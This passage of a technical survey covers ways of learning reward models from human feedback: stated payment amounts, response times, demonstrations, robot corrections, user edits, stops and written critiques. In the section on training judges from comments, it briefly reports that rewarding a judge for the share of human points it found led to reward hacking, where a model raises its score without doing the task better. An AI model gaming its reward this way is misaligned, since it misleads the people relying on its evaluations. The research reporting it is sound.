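Labelers can show only a weak preference even when the difference between two answers is important. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Suppose a hurried labeler's choices reflect only a tenth of the real reward gap. The labeler would then pick A over the fluent but wrong answer C only 55% of the time. A careful labeler would pick the better of two answers at the same rate if their rewards differed by 0.2. Without further assumptions, we can't tell these two cases apart from such choices, however many we collect.

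Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A because B beats C by such a wide margin.

The theorem doesn't cover comparisons between answers to different prompts, and these could provide some of the missing information. But Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons with labels from a reward model that already scored answers to all prompts on one scale. A person would have to work out that scale for themselves.

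### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask labelers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to match the stated amount w:

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

They also derive cardinal DPO, a version of DPO that matches the difference in implied rewards to w. With unlimited, accurate data, training on these amounts provably leads to the most preferred feasible model.

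Labelers made over 25,000 such judgments on pairs of chatbot answers. They reported anecdotally that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. On held-out data, cardinal DPO's mean squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's.

The lower error is weaker evidence than it appears, because only cardinal DPO trained on the quantity being predicted. Suppose the amounts were pure noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model that learned to always predict 0 would have an error of 1, while a model making unrelated predictions with the same mean and variance would have an error of 2. The first would look 50% better without having learned anything about preferences. Whitfill and Slocum also take the fact that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but that model assumes a logistic distribution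 only for the noise in judging a single pair, not for how gaps vary across different pairs.

Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge the models as a whole. Cardinal DPO favoured the model the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO matched the labeler 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33% (ties counted as matches for both). The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the size of the advantage is less certain.

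In a simulation with exact reward differences as labels, cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward. The gains were smaller when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
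| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results were better on important differences and worse on style, which is consistent with the argument. But they were reported without error margins, and both models lost almost all of their Arena-Hard comparisons. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

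The method depends on utility being linear in money, so that a $10 improvement is worth exactly ten $1 improvements. Suppose a labeler states the square root of the true value. The medical correction, worth 100, gets a price of 10, and each stylistic improvement, worth 0.2, gets a price of 0.45. These prices still rank the improvements correctly. But a model that makes 30 stylistic improvements now gets a total of 13.4, more than the 10 for the medical correction, although its true total is only 6.

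The labelers also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite experiments in which stated and real payments were fairly similar. If people overstate every amount by the same factor, the ranking of models stays the same, but it can change if they overstate more for answers that sound serious. A labeler who will never take the medical advice may also have little idea how much the correction is worth to someone who will.

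The theory also assumes that a model's value is the sum of its values on individual prompts. This does not hold, for example, for a developer who would reject any model that ever gives dangerous advice.

Five people produced all the labels, and each training example had one labeler. On a small separate set, their labels agreed about 67% of the time. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation corrects for differences in wealth or generosity, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. Labelers also gave some values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money.

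### Response time

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and measuring this requires no extra work from them. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates with random noise until it reaches one of two barriers, at +a or −a. The barrier it reaches determines the choice. The evidence drifts towards the better answer at a rate equal to the difference in reward, d, which gives

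P(better answer) = σ(2ad)

average decision time = a × tanh(ad) / d

With a = 0.5, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the decision times, in arbitrary units, are:

| Difference in reward | Picks the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.151 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |

Doubling the difference in reward between two options from 3 to 6 barely changes which one people choose, but nearly halves the time they take to decide. Response time is therefore most informative when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found. For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, and much more slowly when response times are added.

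Combining the two formulas gives d = a × (average choice) / (average time), with choices coded as +1 and −1. With this formula alone, any error in the estimated average time carries over to the reward. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction, based on a rough first estimate of the reward, that cancels the main effect of such errors. Their method did better than learning from choices alone in synthetic and partly synthetic tests, including one with images.

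Response times could also help when labels come from different people. If half of the labelers strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the votes split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But the divided group answers faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to use this difference to recover the average preference of an anonymous group, and notes that standard datasets for language models don't record response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model adapting to a new person from a few examples can't always infer that person's reward from choices alone, but can if it also has response times.

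The evidence from real chatbot data is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) doesn't assume an exact formula for response times. It sorts each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger differences in reward. Suppose someone picks A over C in 1.2 seconds and A over B in 2.3 seconds. The target ranking is the gap between A and C, then the gap between A and B, then 0. With the usual rewards, these values are 2, 1 and 0, and the Plackett-Luce model gives this ranking a probability of 0.49. The method ranks choices only within each annotator, so a slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences. In theory, the order of the gaps can be enough to identify utility differences up to a common scale, without anyone stating an amount.

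With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match Bradley-Terry training. The researchers also tried it on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowd workers, and tested the reward models on a newer version of RewardBench. Response times didn't help. Self-reported strength raised the score by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant, while agreement among four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. Measuring agreement is expensive because every pair needs several labels.

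Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues suggest that response times failed because annotators also had to rate strength, fill in categories and write justifications during the timed period. For text, response times also include reading time, which depends on the length and difficulty of the answers. A labeler can also choose quickly because they overlooked something. For example, a labeler who doesn't notice the error in answer C may quickly pick it for its confident tone, and the learner would then record a strong preference for the wrong answer.

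## Demonstrations, corrections and stops

People use comparisons and ratings to judge behaviour the system has already produced. They can also show the system what to do, change what it did or stop it. Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the behaviour.

### Demonstrations as choices

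Under the choice rule, a person who gives a demonstration picks it from everything they could have done. This gives the trajectory-level likelihood:

P(demonstration | r) = exp(β × r(demonstration)) / [sum over all trajectories of exp(β × r(trajectory))]

With the usual three answers and β = 1, a labeler writes A with probability 0.67, so a demonstration of A has a loss of 0.41. A training step on that demonstration changes all three rewards, raising A's with a strength of 0.33 and lowering B's and C's with strengths of 0.24 and 0.09.

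This likelihood assumes that people choose a finished trajectory. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can do that when outcomes depend on chance. The lottery ticket from earlier costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 50. If people could choose the winning trajectory, with its return of 49, declining the ticket would suggest that they didn't want the money.

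The action-level likelihood treats a demonstration as a series of choices between actions:

P(demonstration | r) = product over steps of exp(β × Q(s, a)) / [sum over actions b of exp(β × Q(s, b))]

Buying the ticket is now worth −0.5 and declining it is worth 0, so a person with β = 1 declines 62% of the time.

Baur and colleagues use the optimal values Q\* in this formula, which assumes that the person will act perfectly from the next step on. Ghosal and colleagues use "soft" values, which assume that the person will keep choosing by the same noisy rule and which add a bonus for randomness. Suppose the labeler first decides whether the answer will be correct, and then, if so, whether to write A or B:

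| Likelihood | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Actions, optimal values | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Actions, soft values | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The optimal value of starting a correct answer is 2, the reward for A. The soft value is log(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.31, because it includes both answers that could follow. When each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, the soft version matches the trajectory-level likelihood exactly.

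### Approximating the sum

The trajectory-level sum has a term for every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. For a robot arm that moves continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The action-level sums are much shorter, but their Q-values depend on the reward, so in principle the learner has to solve the task again for every candidate reward.

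Early methods avoided the sum by requiring the demonstration to score higher than the alternatives and penalising violations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning keeps the probabilities and looks for the most likely reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is

β × [features of the demonstration − average features under the current reward]

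The learner can estimate this average by running a policy that follows the choice rule for the current reward. The weights stop changing when the policy's behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations. But each change to the weights requires a new policy, so the method is still slow.

Jeon and colleagues list three approximations from later work. The first fits a quadratic function around the demonstration, which turns the integral into one with a known solution. The second, Laplace's method, is similar but can expand around a different point, such as the best trajectory. The third, which is cruder, keeps only the largest term of the sum. In the example, this gives A a "probability" of 1 whenever A is the best answer, whether it is better by 1 or by 10, so a demonstration of A couldn't be used to tell how much better it is.

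The third approximation, importance sampling, draws trajectories from another distribution and divides each trajectory's term by the probability of drawing it. The resulting estimate is correct on average but can be far off if the sampler rarely produces good behaviour. Suppose it draws A only 1% of the time and splits the rest between B and C. Most small samples then miss A, and the estimated sum is about 3.8 instead of 11.1, which would make the estimated probability of A almost 2.

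Baur and colleagues train a second network to estimate Q alongside the reward model, so that they don't have to solve the task repeatedly. A penalty keeps the two consistent by pulling the reward towards Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. On small gridworlds, their method trained in about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for a sampling method that solved the task repeatedly, and its results were similar or better.

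Language models avoid the problem because they produce one token at a time, so computing the probability of an answer takes only a sum over the vocabulary at each step. Instruction fine-tuning uses this to raise the probability of the labelers' sample answers directly, with no reward model. The policy then learns to copy the labelers, including their mistakes, and has no separate score to help it improve on them.

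### Turning a demonstration into comparisons

Another shortcut treats the demonstration as the winner of a set of comparisons. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes how a robot can slightly deform a demonstrated trajectory and learn a reward that scores the original above each deformed copy. The person only has to give the demonstration.

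For the three answers, a demonstration of A becomes two comparisons, A over B and A over C. The probability of both labels is 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.64, close to the 0.67 from the choice rule. With more alternatives, however, the shortcut exaggerates the evidence. Suppose there are ten identical alternatives, and the demonstration is either better than each of them by 1 or equally good. Under the choice rule, the person is 2.4 times as likely to give the demonstration if it is better than if it is equally good. Ten separate Bradley-Terry comparisons raise that ratio to 45, although the person acted only once.

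The shortcut also assumes that random changes make a demonstration worse. This is reasonable for a skilled demonstrator, but if the demonstrator's hand is shaky, some of the altered copies can be better than the original. The copies also contain little information about very different behaviour, because they all stay close to the demonstration.

Even with the full likelihood, a demonstration can be less informative than a comparison. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback when people were highly reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people made many mistakes. An unreliable demonstrator can produce any of many uninformative trajectories, whereas a well-chosen comparison leaves those out. Baur and colleagues found that demonstrations gave confident estimates of the reward along the demonstrated path but left it undetermined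 in large areas elsewhere.

### Pushing a robot arm

A robot arm usually treats a push as a disturbance. It gives way while the person is pushing and then returns to its planned path. *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) introduced a way for the push to change the rest of the path as well, but without learning a reward. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the changed path as evidence of what the person wants:

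new path = old path + μ × M⁻¹ × push

Here the push is a list of forces, one for each time step, with zeros everywhere except at the moment of contact. The number μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix M determines how it spreads. Suppose a path has five points at height 0, its ends are fixed, and someone pushes the middle point up by 1:

| | Start | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
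| M treats points separately | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M links neighbouring points | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first path jumps up and straight back down, which the person probably didn't intend. The second rises and falls gradually. Developers can set M by hand, find it by optimisation or learn it from human data, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) notes. The choice of M matters because the learner treats the whole new path as intended, including the parts the person never touched.

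Losey and colleagues assume that people weigh the improvement against the effort of making it:

P(new path | old path, r) ∝ exp(r(new path) − κ × [size of the change]²)

A larger κ means that pushing takes more effort. To avoid the sum over all possible pushes, they expand the exponent around the old path. The effort term then has no influence on the learned reward, and the update becomes very simple:

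new weights = old weights + step size × [features of the new path − features of the old path]

If the push raises a "closeness to the table" feature from 0.2 to 0.6, a step size of 0.5 adds 0.2 to that feature's weight. The robot replans with the new weights while still moving.

Dropping the effort term makes real-time learning possible but discards some information. Suppose each centimetre of movement improves the reward by g. The best push is then g/(2κ) centimetres long, so a push of 1 centimetre implies g = 2 if κ = 1 and g = 10 if κ = 5. A small push against a stiff arm can therefore reflect a strong preference, but the simplified update treats it like a small push against a loose arm.

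In simulation, a robot learned to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop after four corrections. A robot that changed its path without learning needed more corrections and more effort. Ten people then tried the learning method on a real robot arm in three tasks, such as keeping a cup upright. In every task, they spent less time and effort pushing it than pushing an arm that returned to its old path. The researchers had shown them the desired behaviour beforehand, so the study tested how well people could teach a goal they were given, not one of their own.

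A correction can also be modelled as an ordinary Bradley-Terry comparison in which the improved behaviour is preferred to the original. This assumes only that the person tends to make things better. The likelihood over all possible pushes also assumes that they chose well among the alternatives, so a good correction provides more information about the reward, but a clumsy one distorts the estimate more.

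### Corrections that change too much or too little

A person who pulls a cup down towards the table may accidentally pull it towards themselves too. The simple update would teach the robot that they want the cup close to their body. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues also tested a rule that updates only the feature that changed most. With a simulated person who made this kind of mistake, the rule reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two methods performed identically. Under this rule, the robot would learn more slowly from someone who meant to change two features with one push.

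Some robot errors take more than one push to correct. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm the right way squeezes or stretches the bag until the person moves the other arm. A learner that interprets the first push in isolation infers that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

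Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence. They add up the rewards of the paths after each correction, giving recent ones more weight, and subtract the total effort. They then compare this score with the best score any sequence of the same length could have achieved under each candidate reward. Nine people each corrected the arms in five trials, and the robot had to identify the intended reward from three candidates:

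| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 82% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| Each correction separately | 31% |

Treating the corrections separately was no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Using the final path alone also worked poorly because people never got every part of it right. In an easier online task with one robot, it worked about as well as using the sequence.

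### Editing a model's text

People often edit a draft from a language model before using it, and unlike paid labelers they do this for their own benefit. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, identify three ways to learn from the same edit:

- Treat the edited text as a demonstration and train the policy to imitate it.
- Treat the edited text as preferred to the original and train on the pair with DPO.
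- Treat the amount of editing as a cost, train a model to predict it, and use reinforcement learning to reduce it.

An edit doesn't automatically follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the person wrote one of the two texts in response to the other. Misra and colleagues prove that it does if the user is more likely to turn B into A than A into B by the same factor that the ideal policy is more likely to write A than B. If the ideal policy writes A 67% of the time and B 24%, that factor is about 2.7, so a user who turns B into A 27% of the time would have to turn A into B 10% of the time. A user seems to have little reason to make a clear answer harder to follow that often, so the condition is best seen as a convenient approximation.

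They tested imitation and DPO with a simulated user, a language model with hidden preferences about style. A "strong" user fixed everything that went against those preferences, while a "weak" user fixed a random selection. After each model trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, a strong user edited its output. The table shows how much this user changed relative to the length of the model's text, so lower numbers are better.

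| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Imitation needs edited text that is close to ideal, and it gained almost nothing from the weak user's edits to summaries. DPO only needs the edit to improve the text. With the weak user's edits, it did better than imitation in both tasks, although the difference for summaries is within the variation between runs. But training with DPO on the strong user's edits made the summaries worse. DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even after the researchers tuned the settings, so the repetition was trimmed before scoring. Combining the imitation and DPO losses worked much better on summaries.

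Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, learn from edits without changing the model's weights. When a user edits a draft substantially, their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference behind the edit, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents and adds a summary of them to the prompt. Users can read and correct these descriptions, which they can't do with a reward model's score.

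Over 200 rounds with a user simulated by GPT-4, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Its drafts still needed about five times as much editing as drafts written with the user's true preferences in the prompt. The preferences depended on the type of document, and inferring one description for all documents led to more editing of summaries than no learning at all.

In a test with three human editors, 60% of CIPHER's summaries needed no changes, compared with 77% when the model had the true preferences. The editors applied preferences that the researchers had given them, so the test shows little about how people edit to suit their own preferences.

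An edit usually has more than one possible explanation. Someone who turns a paragraph into three bullet points may like bullet points, or may only want a shorter text. The lack of an edit is also informative. When the user changes nothing, CIPHER saves the description of the user's preferences that it used to write the text, since the text was evidently good enough. It doesn't ask a language model to explain the lack of an edit, because the model would answer that the user has no preferences.

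### Faults too costly to fix

People don't fix every fault they notice. Suppose a report has a clumsy opening and a flawed argument. Rewriting the opening is worth 0.5 to the user and takes effort worth 0.2. Fixing the argument is worth 2 but takes effort worth 5, so the user fixes only the opening. The three ways of learning from edits then have different effects:

- Imitation teaches the policy to write the flawed argument, because it is part of the edited text.
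- DPO gets almost no evidence about the argument, which is the same in both versions.
- The edit cost makes the report look good, because the user changed so little.

Edit distance measures the amount of editing, which can be a poor guide to how important the edits are. Adding a missing "not" changes one word and may reverse the meaning of a contract, while a change of tone can affect every sentence. The worst answers may receive no edits because users discard them. If the log records only that the text stayed the same, a discarded answer has an edit distance of 0, like a perfect one.

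The weak users in the experiments by Misra and colleagues fixed a random selection of faults, so every preference showed up somewhere in the data and the experiments don't capture this problem. Real users would keep skipping the same faults that take a lot of effort to fix, and more edits of the same kind would not reveal those faults. Asking users whether they used the text would catch some of these cases.

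### Choosing where to stop

A stop takes much less effort than a correction. The off-switch model from earlier gives the person two options, to press the switch or not, but the moment of the press is also informative. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person can see the robot's planned path and chooses where it should end:

P(stop at step t | r) = exp(β × return up to t) / [sum over every step k of exp(β × return up to k)]

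For example, a robot might earn 1 for bringing a parcel into the hall, then cross a rug, and then earn 2 for reaching the door. The learner doesn't know whether crossing the rug costs 0 or 3. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

| Where the path ends | Rug costs 0 | Rug costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | 21% |
| In the hall | 10% | 56% |
| On the rug | 10% | 3% |
| At the door | 76% | 21% |

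If the learner starts with even odds that the person minds the rug, a stop in the hall raises that probability to 85%. If the person lets the robot reach the door, the probability falls to 21%.

### Losing patience

Often the person can't see what is coming and reacts to what has already happened. Baur and colleagues use a hazard model for this, the kind of model that statisticians use for the time until a machine fails. Each step adds its regret to a running total, and older mistakes gradually fade:

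total at step t = ρ × total at step t − 1 + regret of step t

chance of a stop at step t, if none has happened yet = 1 − exp(−η × total at step t)

The number η sets how strict the person is, and ρ sets how long they remember mistakes. Take the robot that loses 1 for every step until it reaches its goal, so that each step away from the goal has a regret of 2. With η = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5:

| Step | Regret | Running total | Chance of a stop if none yet | Chance that the stop comes here |
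|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, towards the goal | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2, away | 2 | 2 | 63% | 63% |
| 3, away | 2 | 3 | 78% | 29% |
| 4, towards the goal | 0 | 1.5 | 53% | 4% |

The stop can come at step 4, when the robot is moving the right way again, because the person may react late.

In the remaining 4% of cases, nobody stops the robot. Statisticians call such a record right-censored, because a stop might still have come after the recording ended. The learner should keep these records, since the likelihood of each is the probability that no stop occurs at any step. Suppose the learner initially considers the two steps away equally likely to be mistakes or harmless. If they were harmless, a stop was impossible, so seeing no stop lowers the probability that they were mistakes from 50% to 4%. If there was a 50% chance that the person wasn't watching, the probability falls only to 34%.

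In this model, the chance of a stop is zero while the robot makes no mistakes, so a single nervous press of the stop button during perfect behaviour would rule out the true reward. Adding a small constant chance of a stop would fix this.

The two models can also attribute a stop to different parts of the robot's behavior. If someone stops a robot in front of a rug, the stopping-point model implies that the path so far was worth keeping and the rest would have been the problem. The hazard model implies that the robot had already done something wrong. The hazard model seems more suitable for a chatbot because the reader can't see the rest of the answer. But someone may stop an answer halfway because they have found what they needed, and neither model accounts for that.

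### What a stop leaves open

A stop shows that something was bad enough to interrupt, but not what the person would have preferred. In the hazard example, a stop at step 3 also doesn't show which earlier step was the mistake. Baur and colleagues found that stops strongly constrained the reward in bad regions but gave little guidance about where to go instead.

Their results on three gridworlds suggest that a learner can compensate if it has enough records. These records include stretches that nobody stopped. In the scores below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a near-optimal policy.

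| Gridworld | 64 comparisons | 64 stop records | 256 stop records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 59 | 17 | 84 |
| Sparse | 70 | 15 | 90 |
| Trap | 75 | 42 | 46 |

With 64 records, stops did much worse than comparisons on every map. With 256, stops were enough to learn good policies on two maps, probably in part because the unstopped stretches showed which behaviour was acceptable. On the third map, the extra records hardly helped. The simulated supervisor followed the hazard model that the learner assumed, calculated regret exactly and never looked away, so stops from real supervisors would probably be less informative.

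## Written feedback and signals from ordinary use

A comment such as "right, but I got lost in the middle" contains more information than a comparison or a rating, because it indicates that answer B is correct but hard to follow around the middle. But the losses described so far need a choice or a number, so developers have to interpret the comment and convert it into a training signal. Chatbot users also reveal what they think without meaning to teach the model, for example by asking the same question again.

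### Literal and pragmatic readings

A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues argue that standing still would be the wrong response, because a person who wanted that would have asked for it. Linguists call an interpretation pragmatic if it takes into account what the speaker could have said instead. The choice rule produces pragmatic interpretations because its denominator includes the other instructions the person might have given.

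Suppose a robot can stand still, walk round a lake to a door, or wade through the lake to the door. The person is equally likely to want it to go to the door or stay where it is. Doing what they want without getting wet is worth 2, the other dry option is worth 0, and wading is worth −2. Each instruction stands for an equal mix of the behaviours that obey it.

| Instruction | Behaviours that obey it | Average reward if the person wants it at the door | Average reward if the person wants it to stay |
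|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not go into the water" | Stand still, walk round | 1 | 1 |
| "Stand still" | Stand still | 0 | 2 |
| "Go to the door" | Walk round, wade | 0 | −1 |

With β = 1, a person who wants the robot at the door gives the first instruction 58% of the time. A person who wants it to stay gives that instruction 26% of the time, because "Stand still" works better for them. Hearing the first instruction therefore raises the probability that the person wants the robot at the door from 50% to 69%. The first instruction has the same average reward in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the instructions the person didn't choose. If "Stand still" had never occurred to them, hearing the first instruction would instead lower the probability from 50% to 45%.

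### Instructions and descriptions

Language can also describe what is good or bad without asking for a particular action. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give the example of a mushroom-picking guide who can either tell a tourist to take the spotted red mushroom or explain that spotted mushrooms are tasty. The description is still useful in a patch without spotted red mushrooms, where the instruction is no help.

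Sumers and colleagues assume that the guide wants to raise the tourist's reward over H choices, of which the guide can see only the first:

usefulness = (1/H) × reward from the visible choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from later choices

Suppose an instruction earns a reward of 2 on the current choice and 0.2 on each later one, while a description earns 1.5 now and 1 on each later choice. The instruction is better if there is only one choice, but over four choices the description averages 1.13 per choice and the instruction only 0.65.

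In an online experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists by picking from a menu of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. They could see the tourist's first patch of mushrooms and knew whether zero, one or three unseen patches would follow. Almost everyone used both kinds of message. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions otherwise, as the formula predicts.

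The researchers then tested how well different listeners could infer the mushrooms' values from these messages. A literal listener earned an average of 0.79 on later patches. A pragmatic listener given the number of patches the guide had in mind earned 0.93, and one that inferred the number earned 0.94. Two listeners that assumed a fixed number earned 0.83 and 0.91. Inferring the number probably worked slightly better than being given it because the participants didn't follow the model exactly.

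Every pragmatic listener in this experiment did better than the literal one, but pragmatic listeners can also do worse. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), this happened when the listener assumed the speaker was thinking further ahead than they were, and so generalised too much from advice about a single choice.

The participants also preferred true descriptions to useful exaggerations. They often described spotted mushrooms as worth +1, their true value, although saying +2 would have led the tourist to better choices. A listener that expected honesty could therefore have inferred more. But the participants chose single messages from menus, and the listeners already knew what each message meant. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) deals with less restricted language, in which one sentence can both ask for an action and partly describe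 the speaker's preferences.

### Training a judge on comments

The simplest way to train on written comments is to have a language model convert each one into a numerical rating. This discards most of the content, so "Right, but I got lost in the middle" and "clear, but one date is wrong" might both become 6 out of 10. It also requires a comment on every answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses comments to train a judge, which can then score answers that nobody has commented on.

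The judge receives a prompt and two answers, writes a critique of both and picks the better one. If it picks the wrong answer, it gets a reward of 0. If it picks the right one, it gets 1, plus a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as a human's. Another language model counts the points that match, and the bonus depends on the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × matching points / (points in the judge's critique + points in the human's critique)

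The bonus addresses a weakness of training on verdicts alone. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right for bad reasons. In one example, the judge chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure, and missed the historical errors in the other. About 26% of correct verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

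Adding the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The researchers then trained one policy with each version of the judge. The policy trained with the bonus version won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, though its lead ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points depending on which model compared the answers.

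The choice of F1 matters because it penalizes the judge for listing faults the human didn't mention. If the human made two points and the judge lists ten possible faults, including both, the judge has found 100% of the human's points, but its F1 score is only 33%. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the share of human points found tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

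Human critiques are also expensive. When only part of the data had critiques, giving the bonus on just that part worked worse than giving no bonus. Training another model to predict the missing bonuses worked about as well as having human critiques for everything, as long as the researchers kept updating that model as the judge's critiques changed.

### Scoring a rubric item by item

A rubric divides quality into separate items. In *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 turned human feedback on pairs of answers into checklists of three to seven items, which the researchers used to evaluate judges. Each claim in a judge's critique could match only one item, so a judge gained nothing by repeating a point in different words.

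To train a policy on a rubric, developers usually use the weighted sum of its item scores as the reward. Suppose the rubric gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for a clear one. Answers A, B and C then score 3, 2 and 1, which are their true utilities plus 1. If both items are worth 1 point, B and C tie, although C is wrong. The weights are a hand-written reward, so they can be wrong in the same ways as any other.

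*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a case in which the total score hides a problem. The researchers trained language models to imitate people, such as students, chatbot users and characters in novels. In one task, two simulated people pursue private goals in conversation, and a judge scores qualities such as believability, the relationship between them and whether they keep their secrets.

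The researchers first trained a model on the scores alone with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model's main score on the conversation task rose from 0.28 to 0.42, but it got worse at keeping secrets. In their method, the judge also writes a critique covering each quality. The policy makes a second attempt after seeing the critique, and both attempts enter the same GRPO group. This raised the main score to 0.47, and secret-keeping declined less.

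Across ten tasks, the model averaged 0.73 when trained with critiques, 0.68 when trained with scores alone and 0.53 before training. But it did slightly worse with critiques at playing characters from novels (0.51 compared with 0.54) and at reproducing students' mistakes (0.56 compared with 0.58).

### Preferring the revision

Developers can also have the policy improve its answer using a critique, then train on the improved answer. As with user edits, this produces an original and an improved version, but the policy writes both.

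Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, use this for maths problems on which every sampled answer is wrong. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, because no answer is above average. Their method summarises what went wrong in a critique, adds it to the policy's context and samples new answers. If only some of these are correct, GRPO can compare them. If all are correct, the policy trains on pairs of new and old answers:

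loss = −log σ(τ × [s(revision) − s(original) − m])

s(answer) = log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] / number of tokens

This is the DPO loss with a length correction and an optional margin m, and τ sets how strongly the difference counts. The average score on eight benchmarks was 46.3, compared with 39.6 for GRPO and 30.2 for the untrained model. But if all the new answers are still wrong after a set number of attempts, the method makes no update, so the hardest problems contribute nothing to training.

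A policy can also learn to use critiques without getting better at answering unaided. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on both its first attempt and its revision. On two of three kinds of logic puzzle, its first attempts were no better than those of a model trained without critiques. On the third, they improved from 13% to 95% correct.

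To improve first attempts more reliably, they train the policy to produce the revision from the original prompt, without the critique:

change in parameters = step size × [reward of the revision − average reward of first attempts] × ∇ log π(revision | original prompt)

Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, and all four revisions are. Comparing each revision's reward with the average for the revisions would give 0 and leave the policy unchanged. Comparing it with the average for the first attempts gives 0.75. In theory, each update should also include a weight, because the policy generated the revision with the critique in its context. But these weights are extreme for long texts. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.006. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and worked better without the weights, although omitting them introduces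 some bias.

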